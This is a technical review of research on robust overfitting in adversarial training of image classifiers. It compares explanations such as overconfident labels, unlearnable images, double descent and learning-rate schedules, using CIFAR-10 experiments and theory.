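If adversarial training contains hidden label noise, long runs should show epoch-wise double descent, as standard training does with flipped labels. Rice and colleagues had treated double descent and robust overfitting as separate phenomena. Dong, Liu and Shang trained for far longer, at a constant learning rate and without weight decay. The robust test error of a fairly large Wide ResNet fell, rose, and fell again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network's error fell and then rose, and a small network's fell throughout. Nakkiran and colleagues had found the same three patterns in standard training with 20% wrong labels.

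On this evidence, robust overfitting can be the middle part of a double descent, and earlier experiments ended before the second descent. The 800-epoch run by Wang and colleagues showed no recovery, but it may also have been too short.

The second descent depends on the learning rate schedule. In runs of 1,000 epochs, it appeared with a smooth cosine schedule and with one in which the rate rises and then falls. It did not appear when Dong, Liu and Shang used the schedule closest to the usual recipe, dividing the rate by ten at epochs 100 and 500. They suspect that the very low rate late in training only delays it. Until someone runs that schedule for longer, the claim that robust overfitting is always the start of a double descent remains a conjecture. A second descent also doesn't prove that label noise is the cause, since a network that learns some features faster than others can produce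 one too.

### Memorising random labels under attack

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) repeated Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment, this time using adversarial training. Random labels are harder to fit under adversarial training because the network has to give the arbitrary label to every allowed perturbation of an image, not just the image itself. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD training and with TRADES. Both methods reached almost 100% robust training accuracy with true labels. TRADES also did so with random labels, but PGD training failed to make progress.

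The network therefore has enough capacity to memorise random labels robustly, and PGD training fails for another reason. Dong, Xu and colleagues trace the failure to unstable gradients. Let $J$ be the loss on the attacked image and $\ell$ the loss on the clean one. For two settings of the weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, they prove that

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1) - \nabla J(\theta_2)\| \le \|\nabla \ell(\theta_1) - \nabla \ell(\theta_2)\| + 2\varepsilon K$$

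where $K$ limits how fast the gradient changes from one image to a nearby one. When the two settings are almost equal, the first term on the right is close to zero but $2\varepsilon K$ is not. A tiny step can switch the attack to a different perturbation, and the gradient then jumps. TRADES avoids this early in training because its loss includes the clean images, which the network fits first. When Dong, Xu and colleagues started PGD training with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the adversarial one, it fitted the random labels too.

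Dong, Xu and colleagues then propose a cause for robust overfitting with true labels. The usual training target is a *one-hot label*, which gives the correct class a probability of 100% and every other class zero. Some images lie close to the boundary between classes, so the targets for their worst allowed perturbations should be less confident. Late in training, the network memorises the one-hot labels of these hard images. They argue that the dataset's labels are too confident as targets for perturbed images, not that the labels are wrong.

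They support this with two observations. First, robust overfitting disappears at small perturbation radii, where one-hot labels suit the perturbed images better. Second, largely the same images are hard for two networks trained from different random starts. The rank correlation of the networks' losses is 0.85, so in about 92% of pairs of images, the same image has the higher loss in both networks. This shows that difficulty depends largely on the image rather than on chance, but a hard image can still have a suitable label.

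### Replacing one-hot labels

Changing the labels is a more direct test. Dong, Liu and Shang first trained one network adversarially, then used its predicted probabilities $p$ as part of the target for a second one:

$$\text{new label} = \lambda\, p + (1-\lambda)\,(\text{one-hot label})$$

They also adjusted how spread out $p$ is with a temperature setting. They chose both settings to minimise the loss on attacked validation images, which should bring the new labels as close as possible to the true probabilities. Dong, Xu and colleagues used *temporal ensembling*, which keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises the network for moving away from that average.

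The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack at 8/255. Label smoothing softens every image's label slightly and by the same amount. In co-teaching, two networks train together, and each selects low-loss images for the other to train on, on the assumption that wrongly labelled images have a high loss.

| Study | Training target | Best epoch | Final epoch | Drop |
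|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, Liu and Shang | One-hot labels | 47.35 | 41.42 | 5.93 |
| Dong, Liu and Shang | Predicted probabilities, standard settings | 48.76 | 46.33 | 2.43 |
| Dong, Liu and Shang | Predicted probabilities, settings chosen on validation images | 49.05 | 48.80 | 0.25 |
| Dong, Xu and colleagues | One-hot labels | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 |
| Dong, Xu and colleagues | Label smoothing | 49.02 | 44.39 | 4.63 |
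| Dong, Xu and colleagues | Temporal ensembling | 50.59 | 49.62 | 0.97 |
| Dong, Xu and colleagues | One-hot labels, co-teaching | 49.60 | 48.49 | 1.11 |

Softening all labels equally removed only about a fifth of the drop, while softening them image by image removed most of it. This suggests the harm comes from confident labels on particular images. The best accuracy also rose, so the flatter curves don't come from holding the network back throughout training.

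However, these interventions do not isolate a single cause. Predicted probabilities soften every label to some extent and also give the new network information about which classes are similar. Temporal ensembling keeps predictions from changing quickly, which could slow memorisation of any kind.

### Why memorising can be cheaper than robustness

A network might memorise perturbed training images because classifying all images robustly takes too many parameters. Li and Li make this precise with a classifier that is correct on clean data but robust only around the training images. Let $f_{\text{clean}}$ be a network that is accurate on clean images but vulnerable to attack. Their classifier is, in effect,

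$$f(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ lies within } \varepsilon \text{ of a training image } x_i \\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The classifier has no robust training error because it correctly labels every allowed perturbation of a training image. A new image almost never lies within $\varepsilon$ of a training image, so the classifier gives it the same label as $f_{\text{clean}}$ would, which is correct without an attack but often wrong under one.

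Li and Li compare how many parameters a ReLU network needs for each kind of classifier, given $N$ training images of $D$ pixel values each. They assume that the classes lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart and that a clean classifier of moderate size exists.

| Classifier | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Accurate on clean images | Polynomial in $D$ |
| Also robust around the training images | The same plus about $ND$, ignoring logarithms |
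| Robust on new images as well | Exponential in $D$ in the worst case |

A classifier that memorises a neighbourhood around every training image needs little more capacity than the clean one, while real robustness can be unachievable. In standard training, the clean classifier is already good enough, so the network doesn't need to memorise these neighbourhoods.

The theoretical parameter counts are a poor match for trained networks. On CIFAR-10, $ND$ is about 154 million, but a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters can still fit perturbed training images closely. Trained networks must therefore fit the images in a way that takes fewer parameters than a separate patch for each one. The exponential requirement is also a worst-case result. Li and Li prove that it holds for some data distribution, but they don't prove that it holds for photographs.

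In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) construct infinitely many networks that have almost no adversarial training error and prove that they still classify new images robustly. The proof requires well-separated classes, fairly unambiguous labels and a small enough perturbation radius. If the true pattern is also smooth, the number of parameters need only grow in proportion to the number of training examples. The paper cites a separation of 0.212 between CIFAR-10 classes, far above the usual radius of 8/255, or about 0.031.

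Fitting an adversarial training set perfectly therefore doesn't have to ruin robustness. But Shi and colleagues designed their networks with knowledge of the data distribution, and they don't show that gradient descent would find them. As in standard training, the question remains why training reaches one perfect fit and not another. Even their networks make more errors under attack than without one.

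### Why robustness can need more data

Adversarial training may also need more images than CIFAR-10 provides. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 theoretical result by Schmidt and colleagues that learning to classify robustly can take far more examples than learning to classify clean data.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an image consists of 10,000 numbers. In one class the numbers follow a fixed pattern of $+1$s and $-1$s, and in the other class the signs are flipped. Each number also contains Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5, and an attack can change each number by up to 0.5. A classifier that used the pattern would almost never make a mistake, because the attack removes at most half of the signal.

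We can estimate the pattern by averaging the training images after reversing those of the second class, and then classify a new image by how well it matches the estimate:

| Training images | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 0.004% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | Practically zero | About 0.4% |

With one training image, the estimate is mostly that image's noise. The errors in the 10,000 weights nearly cancel on a new image, so clean accuracy is excellent. But an attack can exploit all the errors at once, and their combined effect is larger than the signal. Averaging over ten images removes enough noise to prevent this.

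In this example, extra data closes the gap between clean and robust error, which agrees with the effect of generated images in Wang and colleagues' experiments. But the averaging rule isn't trained step by step, so it can't explain why robust error first falls and then rises during training. For the error to rise again, the network must rely more on the noise in individual images as training continues.

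More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, reach a similar limit by a different argument. They prove that if a smooth function fits noisy outputs more closely than the noise should allow, its robust error must be higher on new data than on the training data. Their bound also holds at a radius of zero, so it doesn't explain why adversarial training is worse.

### Small-loss images or unlearnable ones

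To find out which training images cause robust overfitting, researchers have removed or altered some of them, with apparently opposite results.

Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and removed images according to their current loss under attack. Removing small-loss images from the beginning of training eliminated robust overfitting. When they instead removed large-loss images at about epoch 100, before the decline began, robust overfitting still occurred. They conclude that the harm comes from images that the attack no longer makes difficult. The same attack has less effect as the network becomes more robust, and training on images the network already handles well makes the network worse.

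Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, attribute harmful memorisation to images that the network can't learn robustly. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six adversarial training methods with ten random starts each, and tested every network at its most robust epoch. All 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images under attack, and Lee and Chung call these images *robustly unlearnable*. Another 21,899 images were *learnable*, meaning that all 60 networks classified them correctly.

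They then built training sets from learnable images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting became more severe as the share of unlearnable images rose. They also randomly shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images. The network still memorised those images almost perfectly, and the curve of robust test accuracy was practically the same as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images seriously harmed robust test accuracy.

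Feldman and Zhang found that when standard networks memorise unusual images with correct labels, they classify similar test images better. Under adversarial training, however, the shuffling result shows no visible gain in robust accuracy from the correct labels of the unlearnable images. Memorising these images harms the network without the benefit that can offset the harm in standard training.

Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from how and when they sort the images:

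| | Yu and colleagues | Lee and Chung |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Current loss under attack | Misclassification under attack by all 60 networks |
| Stage | Throughout training | Each network's most robust epoch |
| Does an image's group change? | Yes, as its loss changes | No |
| Intervention | Leave out images in a range of losses | Vary the share of unlearnable images, or shuffle their labels |

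An unlearnable image usually has a high loss at the most robust epoch and a low loss at the end of training, after the network has memorised it. By Yu and colleagues' measure, it moves from the large-loss group to the small-loss group. They found that most of the harm came from images that made this move only after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. Leaving out every image once its loss is small would also stop the network from finishing the memorisation of hard images, so the two results can describe the same process at different stages.

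In the training method that Yu and colleagues built on their findings, a "small" loss on CIFAR-10 is any loss below 1.5. That includes even images whose correct class gets a probability of only 23%, which the network may well misclassify.

In the other half of their experiment, Yu and colleagues removed large-loss images at epoch 100. This should have taken out many of the unlearnable ones, yet robust overfitting remained. Perhaps enough moderately hard images were left for the network to memorise. It is also puzzling that co-teaching, which favours low-loss images throughout training, greatly reduces the late drop. Lee and Chung's mixing experiment doesn't settle the matter, because its training sets left out the roughly 22,900 images that some networks learned and others didn't. It is therefore unclear how much those images contribute on the full dataset.

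The number of unlearnable images also does not predict the size of the decline. Lee and Chung found 1,559 of them for a large Wide ResNet, 70% fewer than for ResNet-18. Yet in Yu and colleagues' experiments, the same two kinds of network lost about the same amount of robust accuracy late in training, 6.0 points for the Wide ResNet and 5.9 for the ResNet-18 on AutoAttack. Either a few unlearnable images do as much harm as many, or other images also contribute to the decline.

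The dependence on network size counts against a literal reading of the label noise theory. If a larger network can classify an image robustly, the image's label suits the perturbed versions well enough, and is a bad target only for a network that can't find the features that justify it.

### How memorised noise outweighs a robust feature

Lee and Chung prove that this mechanism works in a small model. Each training example consists of several patches. One patch contains a feature that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise. Most examples have a feature $u$ that the network can represent, and a few have a feature $v$ that it can't.

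The network learns $u$ early, after which the examples containing it contribute little to the gradient. If every example contains $u$, training then changes almost nothing, and robust test error approaches zero. If a few examples contain $v$ instead, they still have a high loss, and the network can fit them only through their noise patches. Its response to that noise grows until an attacker can exploit it on new examples, even ones that contain $u$, and robust test error is then at least about 50%.

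The model makes this result easier to get than it should be, because the attack can change only the patch with the feature during training but can also change the noise patches at test time. The network therefore never trains against the attack that defeats it. The theorem also requires the number of input dimensions to be at least about the square of the number of examples. Lee and Chung's simulation showed the same pattern far outside that range, with 100 dimensions per patch and 200 examples.

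Measurements on CIFAR-10 fit the idea that the network keeps its useful features but becomes easier to attack. Between the most robust epoch and the last one, a ResNet-18 lost robustness on 10.2% of test images and gained it on 3.3%. Without an attack, the final network still classified more than 95% of those 10.2% correctly. Clean accuracy can therefore stay level while robust accuracy falls, because most of these images are still on the correct side of the decision boundary but are now close enough for an attack to push them across it.

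Lee and Chung also tested their account by distilling student networks from robust "teacher" networks. Their theory predicts that students do better when the teacher is uncertain about the images they can't learn. With a confident teacher, the student's robust accuracy fell by 7.2 points late in training, averaged over five distillation methods. With an uncertain teacher it fell by 0.5 points, even though that teacher was less robust. Across 19 teachers, uncertainty on the unlearnable images predicted the student's robust accuracy well, but the teacher's own robustness did not. The teachers also differed in size and training data, so these results strongly support the theory but don't isolate the effect of uncertainty.

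### Features that several classes share

Wei and colleagues suggest that the network also discards useful features. Wheels, for example, indicate both automobiles and trucks. They help the network rule out the eight other CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of an automobile. With one-hot labels, the loss penalises any probability given to "truck". Once the loss is fairly low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features found only in automobiles. The remaining features may not be enough to classify the image correctly under attack.

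To measure this, they calculated how much each feature in the last hidden layer contributes to the score of the correct class on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions for each class and compared the averages between classes. If the averages for automobiles and trucks are similar, the network uses many of the same features for both. In a ResNet-18, this overlap grew until the 108th epoch, when the network was most robust, and had shrunk considerably by the 200th. With distillation, which reduces robust overfitting, the overlap hardly changed between the best and last epochs.

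This could explain why soft labels for each image help, since they can assign some probability to "truck" for an image of an automobile. But the evidence is mostly correlational. Memorising individual images could reduce the overlap as a side effect, and distillation changes much more than the use of shared features. A direct test would preserve the shared features while keeping one-hot labels, and check whether robust accuracy still falls.

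### The role of the learning rate

Robust accuracy usually begins to fall soon after the first cut in the learning rate. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) explains this by treating adversarial training as a game between the network, which lowers the loss, and the attack, which raises it. A lower learning rate makes it easier for the network to memorise fine details of the training images, but the attack gets no stronger. The network then overcomes the attack on the training set by fitting patterns that fail when new images are attacked.

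The timing in Yu and colleagues' experiments agrees with this, because the most harmful images were those whose loss became small after the learning rate was cut. But robust overfitting doesn't require a cut, since Dong, Liu and Shang found it at a constant learning rate. Lowering the rate probably speeds up a process that would happen anyway.

### Which causes experiments have tested

Researchers have tested the labels most thoroughly. Two groups changed the training targets in different ways, kept the images and the attack the same, and removed most of the late decline. Overconfident targets are therefore a likely cause, whether or not we call them label noise. The fixed-perturbation experiment also shows that perturbed images can produce late overfitting in otherwise standard training.

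Experiments have also changed which images the network memorises. In Lee and Chung's mixing experiment, adding hard images made robust overfitting worse, and Yu and colleagues found that interfering with small-loss images prevents it. One version of their method perturbs the weights in the direction that raises the loss on those images. This reduced the late drop in accuracy against AutoAttack from 5.9 points to 0.4 and raised the best accuracy from 48.0% to 50.7%.

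Another version, which multiplies the loss on the same images, stayed at an almost constant accuracy of about 57% under a PGD attack. Under AutoAttack, its best accuracy was only 28%, far below that of ordinary adversarial training. A method can therefore produce a flat curve by making the network harder for one attack to fool, even if it hasn't prevented harmful memorisation.

The effect of the amount of data is also well tested, because Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated images while keeping the number of training steps the same. But no experiment here isolates the loss of shared features. Li and Li's parameter counts explain why memorising is an easy option, but they don't show that a shortage of capacity causes the late decline.

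An experiment could test whether the best-supported explanations, overconfident labels and unlearnable images, describe the same cause. It would use the full CIFAR-10 training set and soften only the labels of the 5,217 unlearnable images. If robust accuracy then stopped falling, the two explanations would describe the same cause. If it kept falling, the other images would have to explain the remaining decline.
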